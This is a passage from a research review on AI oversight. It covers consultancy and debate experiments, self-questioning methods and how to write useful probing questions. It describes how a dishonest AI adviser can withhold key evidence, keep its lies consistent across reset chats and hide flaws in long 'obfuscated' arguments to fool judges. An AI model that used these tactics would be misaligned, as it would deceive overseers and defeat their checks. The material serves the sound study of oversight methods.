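A rough calculation suggests that strategy could raise people's MMLU score from 57.2% to about 76%, close to the 75.4% they actually scored. The calculation assumes that people either know an answer or guess among the four options, so they must know about 43% of the answers to score 57.2% alone. It also assumes that they accept the assistant's answer to every other question, and that those answers are right 57.2% of the time.

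The calculation probably overestimates accuracy, because the assistant is likely to do worse on questions that people can't answer, and people don't always know which ones they can answer correctly. Even so, it leaves little of the actual accuracy for cross-examination to explain. The same calculation for QuALITY gives 72%, compared with the actual 76.8%. People could check the assistant's quotations against the story in QuALITY, which may account for some of the difference.

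Answering what you know and deferring to the model on the rest isn't much use for oversight, though it's a sensible way to use an assistant. This strategy works because the person knows things the model doesn't, and that advantage shrinks as models improve. It also catches no errors on the questions where the person defers.

### The same tactics on unfamiliar subjects

Recchia and colleagues then ran a chat experiment in which participants had little knowledge to contribute. They gave 192 people four two-choice questions each on law, medicine and Lojban. Participants chatted with GPT-3.5 and couldn't look anything up. (The paper's introduction mentions GPT-4, but the methods and results describe chats with GPT-3.5.) A tutorial taught participants the tactics that had seemed to work for people in Bowman and colleagues' study, including the resets.

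Each participant got four questions, three of which the model had answered correctly when the researchers asked it directly. Half the participants could also read the model's arguments for both answers before chatting.

| | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| People before chatting | 55% |
| People after chatting | 69% |
| People after chatting, with arguments for both answers | 73% |
| Model, asked directly | 75% |

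People who only chatted did significantly worse than the model they were questioning (p = 0.003). They would have scored higher by copying its answers. Telling some participants about a possible £6 bonus for good questioning made no significant difference.

In their planned analysis, Recchia and colleagues found no significant overall benefit from showing people both arguments. However, people who saw both were right more often when the model's direct answer was wrong (p < 0.001). That comparison wasn't planned, so it needs repeating, but it concerns the cases that matter most to an overseer. Reading a case for the other answer may have given people a better idea of what to ask about.

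### Catching contradictions

The model's direct answer was wrong in 192 cases, one for each participant, and people reached the right answer in 72 of them. Recchia and colleagues read all 72 conversations to find out how.

In 20 of these cases, the model argued for the right answer this time, so there was no error to catch. In another 12, people gave the right answer by mistake, already knew it, broke the rules by looking it up, or got nothing useful out of the chat. In the remaining 40, people had drawn contradictory statements out of the model, pieced the answer together from its replies to different questions, or both. So people caught about one in five of the model's errors through skilled questioning.

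The researchers didn't count how often the same tactics led people to reject a right answer. It may have been common, since the published averages imply that people ended up wrong on roughly 100 of the 576 questions that the model had answered correctly. A model can change its story under pressure even when its first answer was right, so a contradiction is little more than a reason to check further.

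Looking for contradictions works best on a confused model. Suppose the model that calculated 22 ml for the child's medicine had forgotten to convert pounds to kilograms. In a fresh chat, it would probably say that a dose per kilogram requires a weight in kilograms, and the judge would catch the mistake. But a model that was trying to get 22 ml accepted could claim in every chat that the prescribed rate already allows for pounds. Recchia and colleagues warn that looking for contradictions is unlikely to expose a competent deceiver, or a model whose false beliefs are consistent with each other.

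Resetting the chat could still give the judge some advantage over a lying model. A fresh copy has no access to the earlier answers, and it may answer honestly if the question seems unrelated to the case, such as how many pounds are in a kilogram. But a judge who thinks to ask that has already spotted the problem.

### Questioning an adviser who may be lying

Experiments on consultancy test dishonesty more directly, because the adviser has to argue for the wrong answer half the time. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) used people as advisers in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, most of them from New York University's debating team. The judges answered QuALITY questions without access to the story, seeing only the adviser's arguments and short quotations, which the website marked as genuine. They could keep asking questions for as long as they liked, though this slightly lowered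 their score.

Judges were right 74% of the time in these consultancies, and 84% when two people debated in front of them. Dishonest human consultants fooled them 40% of the time. The judges would also have scored better on average by answering 50–50 on every question at the start and stopping, because the scoring penalized confident mistakes and deducted points for extra rounds.

GPT-4 was much less convincing than the debaters when arguing for the wrong answer. Judges were right 87% of the time when it argued for the wrong answer, compared with 74% when it argued for the right one. Once a judge spotted a clumsy lie, the right answer was obvious, but when GPT-4 argued for the right answer, it could never fully remove the judge's suspicion. These results are from 2023, and current models may not be as easy to catch.

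*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-4-Turbo as the adviser on the same kind of question, and picked the most persuasive of 16 versions of each argument. Human judges were right 60% of the time with no help, 78% in consultancy and 88% in debate. With an AI judge, making the consultant more persuasive lowered accuracy, because this helped wrong answers more than right ones.

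Both research teams also examined why judges in consultancies made mistakes. The most common reason was that judges couldn't get the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. This contributed to 52% of the errors with human consultants in Michael and colleagues' study and 74% of the consultancy errors in Khan and colleagues' study. Gullibility, where the judge went along with a consultant who had no plausible evidence, contributed to only 14% of the consultancy errors in the latter study.

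A dishonest consultant would quote the lines that seemed to support its answer and leave out the ones that disproved it. Judges often suspected this and asked for the missing evidence, but the consultant didn't provide it. The judges then had no way to tell whether the consultant was withholding evidence or had none to give.

Khan and colleagues also tested whether it matters who asks the questions. They compared *interactive consultancy*, in which the human judge questioned the consultant, with *static consultancy*, in which GPT-4-Turbo asked the questions and the human decided after reading the transcript. They found no significant difference. Letting judges question the two sides in a debate didn't improve accuracy either. This surprised the researchers, because judges could ask about whatever they were most unsure of.

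The static version is an early test of AI-written questions, though the model questioned the consultant, not the judge. It suggests that a model can take over the questioning without much loss. But GPT-4-Turbo was questioning a copy of itself, and like the human judges it hadn't read the story, so it had no more information than they did about where the damaging evidence was. There was also no version in which the consultant presented its case without being questioned, so the 18-point gain over unaided judges could have come entirely from the consultant's quotations.

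The evidence on whether extra questions help is mixed, at least for AI judges. In a 2024 study by Kenton and colleagues, AI judges did no better with three rounds of questioning the consultant than with one. In open consultancy, even after three rounds, they trusted wrong answers about as much as right ones. Khan and colleagues' AI judges improved somewhat with more rounds, apparently because they became less inclined to agree with the consultant.

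### Human judges in 2025 and 2026

Newer experiments with people have produced less favourable results for consultancy. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judged claims about COVID-19 before and after a consultancy or a debate. Some judges held mainstream views on COVID-19 and others were sceptics.

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) used Claude Opus 4.5 as the adviser. The topics were little-known scientific and technological developments, such as mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image molecules). The researchers balanced the groups so that about half the judges started with a false belief about the general topic.

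| | Consultancy, before → after | Debate, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 claims (2025) | 61.4% → 60.0% | 63.2% → 70.1% |
| Scientific developments (2026) | 51.3% → 48.8% | 41.3% → 57.6% |

Consultancy didn't improve accuracy in either study. In the COVID-19 study, it also tended to make people more confident regardless of whether they were right, which is a serious flaw in a method meant to help overseers.

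The case for debate in the 2026 study is a little weaker than the table suggests. The debate group started ten points lower, so it had more room to improve. The published percentages imply groups of only about 80 and 90 people, so the nine-point gap between their final scores could easily be due to chance. The COVID-19 study had 448 sessions of each kind, and its ten-point gap was statistically significant.

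Carro and colleagues also ran consultancies with Claude Sonnet 4 as the judge, and its accuracy fell from 84.4% before the consultancy to 76.6% afterwards. A judge that already answers most questions correctly has more correct answers to lose when it consults an adviser that is wrong half the time.

Consultancy raised people's accuracy from 60% to 78% in Khan and colleagues' 2024 study but did not improve it in Carro and colleagues' 2026 study. The later study used a much stronger model as the adviser, but the evidence available to the judges also differed. Khan and colleagues' judges knew nothing about the story, and software confirmed that the consultant's quotations came from it. In a survey, 81% of these judges said they relied mostly on quotations. AI judges in the same study did worse when they saw only the arguments, without the quotations. Carro and colleagues' judges had no source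 text of this kind, so they depended much more on the adviser's word.

### What a model could add by supplying the questions

Letting judges ask whatever they like seems to improve their verdicts very little. Part of the trouble is that someone who hasn't read the story doesn't know which scene the consultant is avoiding, so they can only ask something general like "Is there any evidence against your answer?"

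A better question doesn't help much, though, if nothing constrains the adviser's answer. Zhang and colleagues base their guarantees for this kind of exchange partly on how often a check misses a false claim. Suppose each question has a 50% chance of exposing a false answer, independently of the others. Three questions would then miss only one false answer in eight. But if the adviser can always make up a reply that fits its story, each question has almost no chance of exposing it, and asking more achieves little. That may be why extra rounds didn't help Kenton and colleagues' judges.

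A model that writes questions for the judge could help with the first problem if it knows more than the judge. Imagine a story in which a captain turns the ship around because the crew has mutinied. A dishonest consultant claims the ship was low on fuel and quotes a line about the fuel gauge. A judge who hasn't read the story has no reason to ask about the crew. A second model that has read it could suggest asking, "What does the first mate say to the captain just before the ship turns? Please quote it."

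That question puts the consultant in a difficult position without asserting a flaw. The consultant can quote the line about the mutiny, refuse, or make up a quotation that the software will fail to verify. The judge learns something from any of these responses. The GPT-4-Turbo questioner in static consultancy couldn't have asked this question because it had no access to the story.

None of these experiments tested a questioner who had read the source. The nearest thing is debate, where an opponent who knows the story can bring up a scene the other side left out. In both story experiments, human judges did about ten points better with a debate than with a consultancy. But an opponent also argues for an answer and quotes the evidence directly, so a model that only suggested questions might help judges less. The AI-written research questions led people to sources the adviser couldn't tamper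 with, but many of them were weak questions.

The suggested question about the first mate also works only if there is a text to quote. In a dispute over something like the safety of mirror life, where the judge has no source to check, a dishonest adviser can answer even a very good question with another plausible claim.

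## What happens when models ask and answer their own questions?

A language model can also question itself, with no judge involved. Researchers developed several methods for this in 2022 and 2023, mostly to improve the answers of models that did little reasoning before replying. These experiments are also relevant to judges, because a model can answer the same checking question with or without seeing the draft, which is hard to arrange with a person.

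### Two facts and one conclusion

*Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) uses the example of whether the bands The Shins and Paramore formed in that order. A model may give both years correctly when asked for each one and still get the comparison wrong. This failure to answer a question despite answering its parts is called the *compositionality gap*. Ofir Press and colleagues proposed self-ask in 2022 to narrow it.

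Self-ask does all its questioning and answering in a single prompt. As Instructor PHP's *follow up questions*, a page of software documentation, describes it, the model first decides whether it needs follow-up questions at all. For the two bands, the result would look something like this:

1. Are follow-up questions needed? Yes.
2. When did The Shins form? In 1996.
3. When did Paramore form? In 2004.
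4. Final answer: yes, The Shins formed first.

Radhakrishnan and colleagues tested nearly the same format with an early Claude model on 1,200 multiple-choice questions. The model scored 79.7% when it answered straight away, 85.6% when it first wrote and answered sub-questions, and 86.0% with *chain of thought* (ordinary step-by-step reasoning). So the gain probably came from working through the problem before answering rather than from the question format.

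### Checking a draft without looking at it

Self-ask splits up a problem before the model answers it. Chain-of-verification asks its questions afterwards. Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues (2023), in *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models*, describe four steps:

1. The model drafts an answer.
2. It writes questions that would check the facts in the draft.
3. It answers those questions.
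4. It revises the draft to fit the answers.

In one example, ChatGPT listed Hillary Clinton among politicians born in New York City. When asked only where Clinton was born, it answered Chicago, and its revised list left her out.

The main experiments used Llama 65B, a model from early 2023. Only about 17% of the names in its lists were correct, yet it answered about 70% of the individual checking questions correctly. Chain-of-verification raised the share of correct names to 36%.

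The lists also became much shorter. Wrong names fell from an average of 2.95 per list to 0.68, and right names fell from 0.59 to 0.38. The second drop, which Dhuliawala and colleagues call relatively small, means that the checking removed more than a third of the right names. In oversight, those removals would be false alarms. The method did better on short biographies, where the share of supported facts rose from 55.9% to 71.4%. By a rough calculation, it cut wrong facts per biography from about 7.3 to 3.5 and right facts by only about 0.5.

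Dhuliawala and colleagues also varied what the model could see while it answered the checking questions. A model that can see its draft tends to repeat the draft's mistakes. On the biographies, the share of supported facts was 60.8% when the model wrote and answered the questions with the draft in view, and 63.7% when it answered each one in a fresh prompt without the draft. Adding a prompt that compared each answer with the draft and flagged conflicts helped more than hiding the draft had, raising the share to 71.4%.

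The wording of the questions mattered a little too. On a harder set of lists, 22% of the names were right when the model used open questions such as "Where was Clinton born?", compared with 19% when it used yes/no questions. In some examples, ChatGPT tended to agree with the claim in a yes/no question, whether it was true or false.

A model gets no new information by asking and answering its own questions. *Reducing Hallucinations in Large Language Models Through Integrated Self-Verification and Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) warns that in specialised fields such as engineering, a model that checks itself from memory may confirm a wrong answer.

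### One model cross-examines another

In *LM vs LM* (Cohen, Hamri and colleagues, 2023), one model cross-examined another about a factual claim. The examiner asked questions, followed up for up to five rounds, and then judged whether the claim was correct. It had no sources and looked only for contradictions. One claim was that the Greek god of marriage is Hera. When the examiner asked who the god of marriage is, the other model named Hymenaeus, and the examiner rejected the claim.

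The examiner and the witness were often the same model with different instructions. ChatGPT caught 76% to 84% of its own false claims, depending on the question set, when it examined each claim three times and took the majority verdict. Just asking it "Are you sure?" caught 18% to 36%. The published figures imply that cross-examination also rejected roughly 3% to 15% of the true claims, and the rates were higher on the question sets where ChatGPT made more mistakes.

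Cohen and colleagues also had the models write false claims on purpose. ChatGPT caught 87% to 99% of these, 10 to 18 percentage points more than it caught of its genuine mistakes on the same sets. A deliberate falsehood, such as one that puts the town of Fontenay in Antarctica, is likely to contradict the model's other answers, while a genuine mistake may be consistent with them. Experiments with planted flaws can therefore make self-questioning look more effective at catching genuine mistakes than it is.

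The failures support the same conclusion. In a sample of transcripts the researchers read, the witness had answered at least one question wrongly in about 80% of the cases where the examiner accepted a false claim. Another claim was that an octahedron has eight corners, when it has six. Asked how many corners there are, the witness repeated eight and added that three edges meet at each one. Both statements are true of a cube, so an examiner looking for contradictions would find none.

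### Reasoning that the answer depends on

Radhakrishnan and colleagues were more interested in whether a judge can learn anything from a model's written reasoning than in accuracy. Reasoning is *faithful* if it reflects how the model reached its answer.

"Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning" compared chain of thought with two ways of using sub-questions. In one, the model wrote and answered all the sub-questions in a single pass. In the other, called *factored decomposition*, it answered each sub-question in a separate context, without seeing the original question. One test put a mistake into the reasoning to see whether the final answer changed. In another, the user suggested a wrong answer.

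| | Accuracy | Final answers that changed after an inserted mistake | Accuracy lost when the user suggested a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | 86.0% | 9.6% | 21.3 points |
| Sub-questions in a single pass | 85.6% | 28.7% | 29.1 points |
| Sub-questions in separate contexts | 81.8% | 33.6% | 9.2 points |

With chain of thought, the model kept its answer about nine times in ten when a mistake was inserted into its reasoning. This suggests that the answer often didn't depend on the reasoning, but the model rewrote everything after the mistake and may sometimes have corrected it in a later step.

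The last column shows that sub-questions in a single pass gave no protection from the user's suggestion, and the model did worse with them than with chain of thought. Answering the sub-questions in separate contexts cut the loss by more than half. A sub-question such as "When did Paramore form?" gives no hint of which answer the user favours. Separate contexts also lowered accuracy on ordinary questions by about four points.

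### Models that reason by default

Current models usually reason at length before they answer, even when not asked to, so the older results are hard to apply to them. In *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought* (2026), models that were supposed to give only an answer often wrote long replies anyway. On a set of maths problems, those long replies closed 47% of the gap between answering with no reasoning and answering with chain of thought. A "direct" answer from such a model may already include the reasoning that self-ask was meant to add.

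In *Decomposed Prompting Does Not Fix Knowledge Gaps*, Madhwal, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested nine models on 1,433 multi-step questions without a search engine. People had checked all the sub-questions by hand, so badly split questions couldn't explain wrong answers. The table shows the accuracy of four of the models on two of the six question sets: Bamboogle, which comes from the inventors of self-ask, and MuSiQue, which is harder.

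| | Bamboogle: direct | Sub-questions together | Sub-questions separately | MuSiQue: direct | Sub-questions together | Sub-questions separately |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 31.7% | 58.5% | 61.0% | 23.0% | 25.8% | 26.2% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 45.5% | 72.3% | 68.3% | 24.5% | 34.1% | 31.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85.4% | 87.0% | 86.9% | 47.5% | 52.5% | 45.5% |
| GPT-5.1 | 84.6% | 87.8% | 87.0% | 53.9% | 54.3% | 46.1% |

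The weaker models gained a great deal on Bamboogle. GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro gained almost nothing there, and on the other five datasets both did worse when they answered the sub-questions separately. Stronger models have since overtaken both and presumably need the help even less.

Madhwal and colleagues found another use for the sub-questions. If a model's direct answer and its step-by-step answer differ, at least one must be wrong, so the model should say "I don't know". They asked models, for example, which founding member of the European Union has the northernmost capital. A model might answer "the Netherlands" directly but "Germany" after listing the capitals, because Berlin is slightly further north than Amsterdam. Across the nine models, such differences were a better sign of error than the standard measures of a model's uncertainty.

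In the best reported case for Gemini 2.5 Pro, correct direct answers agreed with the step-by-step answer more than 50 times as often as they disagreed with it. That figure is less impressive than it sounds, because the ratio would be 9 if the two answers agreed 90% of the time whether or not they were right. Checking for agreement also can't catch a false claim that both answers share. Still, an overseer with little time could reasonably start with the outputs where the two answers differ.

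Sub-questions are also used in training. In *Adaptive Ability Decomposing for Unlocking Large Reasoning Model Effective Reinforcement Learning* (2026), one model learns to write sub-questions that guide another model's reasoning.

### Looking up the answers

If a model's own memory is the problem, one remedy is to let it search. Recchia and colleagues tried this with the kinds of long legal, medical and Lojban questions they had given to people. They adapted SAFE (Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator), which breaks a text into small factual statements and checks each one with Google searches.

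Claude 3.5 Sonnet first turned each problem and its own answer into a few sub-questions with one-sentence replies. A filter removed replies that a search couldn't verify. SAFE then marked the remaining statements as supported, unsupported or irrelevant, and Claude used all of this to give a final verdict. The result was no better than asking the model directly.

Recchia and colleagues don't say why it failed, but the example of the child's medicine shows one possible reason. The child does weigh 44 pounds, the prescription is 10 mg per kilogram, and 44 times 10 is 440, so each statement is correct when checked separately. The error is multiplying a weight in pounds by a dose per kilogram, and a list of separate facts doesn't include that step.

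The researchers also tested whether a model could learn to question itself by copying people. They showed GPT-3.5 a chat in which a participant had questioned it, and told it to imitate that person's strategy on 72 new questions. GPT-3.5 normally got 75% of these right. The most helpful of the 192 participants' chats raised its score to 84.9%, though luck probably explains part of that gain because it was the best of 192 attempts. The participant behind that chat had unusually long conversations, which Recchia and colleagues think worked much as chain of thought does, by giving the model more steps in which to reconsider.

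### What a human judge can borrow

People should also benefit from answering a checking question without the draft in view, then comparing their answer with the draft as a separate step. A judge who works out that step 3 needs kilograms and then reads on has skipped the comparison. A form with the questions "What unit does step 3 need?" and then "What unit does it use?" would force the judge to make it.

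A judge who has read an argument can't forget it, so the nearest human equivalent to a fresh context is to give the questions to a colleague who hasn't seen the answer. That takes a second person's time, whereas a model can answer dozens of separate questions at once very cheaply.

A fresh context also doesn't correct errors in the model itself. When one model writes the draft, the questions and the answers, the same false belief can affect all three. Suppose each of five checking questions has a 50% chance of exposing a wrong answer. If the chances are independent, only about 3% of wrong answers escape all five. But if a fifth of the wrong answers come from a false belief that the model repeats every time, more than 22% escape. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) expect the same problem when AI systems do safety research, because copies of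 a model share weights and training data and so tend to make the same mistakes.

A person who looks up the answers in an independent source avoids part of this problem, but the model still chooses the questions.

### Flaws that hide among many steps

Splitting a problem into questions works best when the flaw is in one place and somebody can find it. Barnes and Christiano (2020), in *Debate update*, found that a dishonest debater can often make the flaw too hard to locate. They had people debate physics problems in front of human judges, under rules that split each argument into smaller and smaller claims. In what is called the *obfuscated arguments problem*, a dishonest debater could make an argument so long that neither side knew which step was wrong, even though both knew the conclusion was false.

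Barnes and Christiano's simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a number 617 digits long. A standard test proves that it isn't prime, but finding its factors is far harder. A dishonest debater picks a number X and argues that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none above it. At least one of these claims must be false, but the honest debater can't tell which without learning something about the factors, and can only say that there is a mistake somewhere. Barnes and Christiano don't think this trick would fool a judge, who could see that one side's proof is much easier to check. They found the physics versions harder to tell from honest arguments.

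A debater defending a false answer picks a claim that would probably be true if the answer were right, and that has about a 50% chance of being true if it is wrong. They argue that the claim is true and supports the answer, and then defend the claim in the same way. After enough rounds, the answer rests on many plausible claims, some of them false. The debater doesn't need to know which ones are false, so questioning them doesn't expose the flaw. The rules also allowed debaters to question an earlier copy of their opponent. This stopped people from changing what they said they had meant, but the copy doesn't know where the flaw is either.

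If one step of a 100-step argument contains a fatal flaw, a judge who asks about ten random steps has a 10% chance of picking the flawed one. So if the judge starts out 50% confident that the argument is sound, finding no flaw in those ten steps should raise that confidence only to about 53%.

The doubt can also be spread across all the steps. In some of the honest arguments that Barnes and Christiano mapped out, the two sides' estimates for any single final claim were no further apart than about 100% and 96%. But suppose an argument needs 30 independent claims to be true. Its conclusion is about 74% likely if each claim is 99% likely, and only about 29% likely if each is 96% likely. Few judges could tell a 96% likely claim from a 99% likely one by asking a question about it.

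*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) describes a method in which one AI, the prover, splits a problem into claims, and another, the estimator, only has to estimate how likely each claim is. The prover then picks an estimate to dispute and argues that it is too high or too low. The estimator can therefore resist a false argument without finding the flaw. But the method is only guaranteed to accept a correct argument if small errors in the estimates don't greatly change its conclusion. It may fail to accept other correct arguments, which is safer than accepting false ones but makes the method less useful.

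### Questions that still need judgement

Unlike the dose problem, much of the work that overseers care about doesn't split neatly into questions with definite answers. Bowkis and colleagues consider deciding whether a new AI system is scheming, meaning covertly pursuing a hidden goal. One sub-question would be how relevant an experiment on a different model is to the new system. Experts could disagree about that even with all the facts, and a wrong answer could undermine the whole assessment. Splitting the job up still helps if each part is easier to judge than the whole, but Bowkis and colleagues say nobody yet knows how often this is true of alignment research.

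Combining the answers can be just as hard. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each give some evidence that a system isn't scheming. If all ten rely on the same unproven theory of how AI systems behave, they may all be wrong together. An overseer who asks about one paper at a time could easily miss this and, after getting a fair answer each time, reasonably feel reassured by the combined evidence.

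## What makes a probing question useful, and can a model be trained to ask it?

A model that can write questions can also write useless ones, as experts found when they rated GPT-4's research questions about its own wrong answers. A good probing question should pass four tests:

1. It touches a point on which the verdict turns.
2. The judge can answer it with the means at hand.
3. Its answer would differ between a sound output and a flawed one.
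4. It doesn't hint at the answer.

These tests are a proposal. They fit the experiments on questions, but no study has tried them as a set. Here is how three questions about the 22 ml dose do on them:

| Question | Verdict turns on it | Judge can answer | Answer would differ | No hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which units do the weight and the prescribed rate in step 3 use? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
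| Does the dose depend on the child's weight? | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Isn't 22 ml far too much for this child? | Yes | No | Yes | No |

The question about units passes every test. Both units are in the problem, and they would match if the calculation were sound. The second question is easy and concerns something essential, but the answer is yes whether the dose is right or wrong. The third suggests that the dose is too large, but a judge who doesn't know the medicine can't tell whether it is. A pharmacist might know at once, so a question's usefulness can depend on who is judging.

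Even the question "What unit of weight does step 3 need?" narrowly fails the third test, because the answer is kilograms whether or not the model made the mistake.

Questions meet the third test to varying degrees, because a questioner rarely knows what the flaw is. Suppose a question gets a troubling answer for 30% of flawed outputs and 3% of sound ones. A judge who thought there was a 25% chance of a flaw should raise that estimate to about 77% after a troubling answer. If 30% of sound outputs also produced a troubling answer, the judge should keep the estimate at 25%, however worrying the answer sounds.

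### Lists of question types

One way to produce questions is to work from a list of types. In *Questions*, Fischer, Schraffenberger and colleagues (2025) set out ten types of question for people who make decisions with a machine's advice. They started from a guide to Socratic questioning, which sorts questions by the part of someone's reasoning they examine, such as its purpose, information or assumptions. They combined it with a bank of more than 50 questions that users commonly ask about AI systems, matched to the explanation techniques that can answer them.

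Fischer and colleagues then reversed the direction of the questions. If an explanation technique shows that the system relied heavily on one symptom, the system asks the doctor whether that symptom is the right one to focus on. Their medical examples include:

| Type | Example, slightly reworded |
|---|---|
| Case information | When did the patient have the recorded operation? |
| Training data | Does the dataset lack relevant data? |
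| Alternatives | Could this patient have a different condition? |
| Model behaviour | Would you suggest the same treatment if the patient were five years older? |
| The doctor's assumptions | What are you taking for granted? |

The question about the operation is a good one because a patient's file may record earlier spinal surgery only as a number, without the date or the part of the spine, and both affect whether another operation is likely to work. "What are you taking for granted?" could be asked about any decision, so it does badly on the third test.

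A list like this can keep a questioner from asking about the same thing every time. But the questioner still has to work out which of the ten types matters for a given output, and the taxonomy remains untested on real decisions.

### Questions from patterns of argument

Argumentation theory offers more specific questions. The philosopher Douglas Walton and colleagues catalogued *argument schemes*, common patterns of reasoning that are plausible but can fail, and listed *critical questions* that test each one. *Benchmarking Critical Questions Generation* (Calvo Figueras and Agerri, 2025) gives the example of someone who says you don't need sunscreen today because Dr Smith says it isn't necessary in May. This is an argument from expert opinion, so the questions include whether Smith is an expert in skin care, whether other experts agree, and what Smith actually said.

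*Critical Questions Generation* (2024) proposed that language models write such questions for any argument. Calvo Figueras and Agerri built their benchmark from 220 passages from debates and online discussions. Journalists and fact-checkers labelled nearly 5,000 questions about these passages. A *useful* question is one whose answer could challenge an argument in the passage. An *unhelpful* question is valid but unlikely to do so. An *invalid* question can't, for example because it would fit any text or only tests reading comprehension.

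None of the eleven models tested averaged more than 57% useful questions, though all of them are now old. Some relied on templates. In half of their questions, two Qwen models asked either how the speaker addresses a related matter or what evidence the speaker gives for a claim. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had the best average, also repeatedly asked for evidence, but it chose better claims to ask about.

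Thirteen teams then competed on this task. Each system wrote three questions for each of 34 passages, and *Overview of the Critical Questions Generation Shared Task* (Calvo Figueras, Bengoetxea and colleagues, 2025) reports the percentage of each system's questions that were useful. The counts below are calculated from those percentages.

| System | Useful questions (of 102) | Score |
|---|---|---|
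| ELLIS Alicante (winner) | 69 | 67.6% |
| COGNAC (second) | 64 | 62.7% |
| Better of two simple baselines | 54 | 52.9% |
| Other baseline | 45 | 44.1% |
| Lowest-scoring team | 39 | 38.2% |

The winning team's system produced only 15 more useful questions than an ordinary model given a plain prompt. Three of the top four teams gave their systems information about argument schemes, but other teams found that this made the questions rigid or didn't help.

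A question labeled useful in this competition may not help an overseer. The label covers roughly the first of the four tests. The annotators didn't check whether a reader could answer the question, or whether the answer would differ between a good argument and a bad one. "What evidence supports this claim?" can be labeled useful even when the claim has excellent evidence. Calvo Figueras and Agerri leave the effect on human readers to future work.

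### Writing many questions and choosing one

The winning system wrote eight questions per passage, and a second step chose three. Favero, Frases and colleagues (2025), in *ELLIS Alicante at CQs-Gen 2025*, measured how much this selection step helped, using smaller models than in their winning entry. Questions picked at random were useful 55.9% of the time, and questions picked by a model were useful 59.3% of the time. A perfect selector would have reached 93.5%. The model had usually written enough useful questions, but the selector often failed to pick them.

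Calvo Figueras and Agerri ran into the same problem when they asked models to label questions as useful, unhelpful or invalid. No model scored above 0.1 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement with human labels and 1 is perfect agreement. Models did much better when they only had to match a new question to one that people had already labelled, but a questioner working on a new output has no labelled questions to match against.

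This makes it hard to interpret studies in which models grade the questions. In *Reflecting in the Reflection*, Holub, Ryymin and Alves (2026) had one model draft a question for school pupils while another coached it by asking about the draft. A stronger model rated the resulting questions as deeper and more relevant than questions written in one go. It also preferred questions from dialogues that the coach could end early to questions from dialogues fixed at five or ten rounds, since long dialogues tended to drift or make the question too complicated. These ratings don't measure whether the questions helped anyone.

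MAIKE, a chatbot for school essays, has a more explicit way of choosing. As Favero, Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Is Not Writing*, describe it, the system first diagnoses weaknesses in the essay. One question-writer then asks about weak passages, and three others ask about the essay's logic, its persuasiveness and its treatment of opposing views. Together they write eight questions, and another model picks one by these criteria, in order of priority:

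1. It addresses a weakness in the diagnosis.
2. The student can answer it without outside research.
3. Its scope is appropriate.
4. It doesn't repeat an earlier question.
5. It is Socratic in form.
6. It is clear.

The top two criteria closely match the first two tests for an overseer's questions. MAIKE has no equivalent of the third test, perhaps because a student can improve a decent essay by answering almost any sensible question, whereas a judge has to accept or reject.

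In a classroom study with 65 students, those who used MAIKE spent more of their dialogue on ideas than those who used an ordinary chatbot (56% against 44%). The study was exploratory and too small to establish whether the MAIKE users' essays improved more. MAIKE also depends on its diagnosis, so it may never ask about a weakness the diagnosis misses.

### Asking for challenge in the prompt

Simply telling a model to ask challenging questions can fail almost completely. In *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked*, Nepal, Soh and colleagues (2027) audited 17,930 turns of conversation between a GPT-4o agent and people thinking about their careers. (The paper appeared in September 2026, ahead of a 2027 conference.) The agent was instructed to ask "open-ended, clarifying, and gently challenging follow-up questions". It challenged people in 1.2% of its turns, and 55% of participants went through the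 whole programme without being challenged. An earlier version of the agent, whose instructions didn't mention challenge, challenged people in 1.1% of turns.

The agent asked an open question in 79% of its turns. It also largely followed rules that anyone could check, such as a limit of two sentences per reply, which it met 72% of the time. But it praised people in about half its turns, despite instructions not to be overly agreeable.

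A turn counted as a challenge only if the agent raised a doubt or counterpoint that the person hadn't. A neutral question about units would probably have counted as an ordinary question, so the audit doesn't show that GPT-4o can't write probing questions. The two human coders also agreed less on challenges than on any other category. Still, someone who wrote those instructions and watched the agent ask repeated questions could easily have believed it was challenging people.

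Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Tackling the Root of Misinformation by Teaching Laypeople about Logical Fallacies*, found something similar in simulated lessons on bad arguments. GPT-4o never explicitly challenged the student in 53% of the dialogues. In 90% it relied on one strategy, suggesting that the student consider the broader context and balance different perspectives. Their own tutor splits the student's argument into a claim, the evidence for it and the assumption that connects them. Fixed rules then determine whether it asks for evidence, questions the assumption or rebuts the argument. Twenty people who tried it rated it above ordinary models.

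Nepal and colleagues suggest giving a separate model the sole job of raising one counterpoint per session, then counting how many counterpoints it raises. They haven't tested this. An overseer could similarly check a sample of the questions against the four tests instead of assuming that the prompt worked.

### Training on experts' ratings

In *IntelliAsk*, Sharma, Vats and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write better questions, though not for overseers. The goal was to ask the questions a good peer reviewer would ask about a scientific paper. They first trained a model to imitate real reviewers' questions. It picked up the reviewers' tone, but its questions stayed shallow.

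They then had experts rate 572 questions on effort (does answering it take real thought?), evidence (does it draw on specific content in the paper?) and grounding (does it concern this paper in particular?). A second model learned to predict the ratings, and its predictions served as the reward for training the question-writer. Human raters scored the results out of 3:

| Source of questions | Average score |
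|---|---|
| Human reviewers | 1.57 |
| o3 | 0.80 |
| IntelliAsk | 0.66 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.60 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.05 |

Training on ratings can bring a fairly small model close to larger ones, though human reviewers were still far ahead. The gap between IntelliAsk and Qwen2.5-32B may overstate the gain from training, because Sharma and colleagues compare IntelliAsk with the newer Qwen3-32B on other tests.

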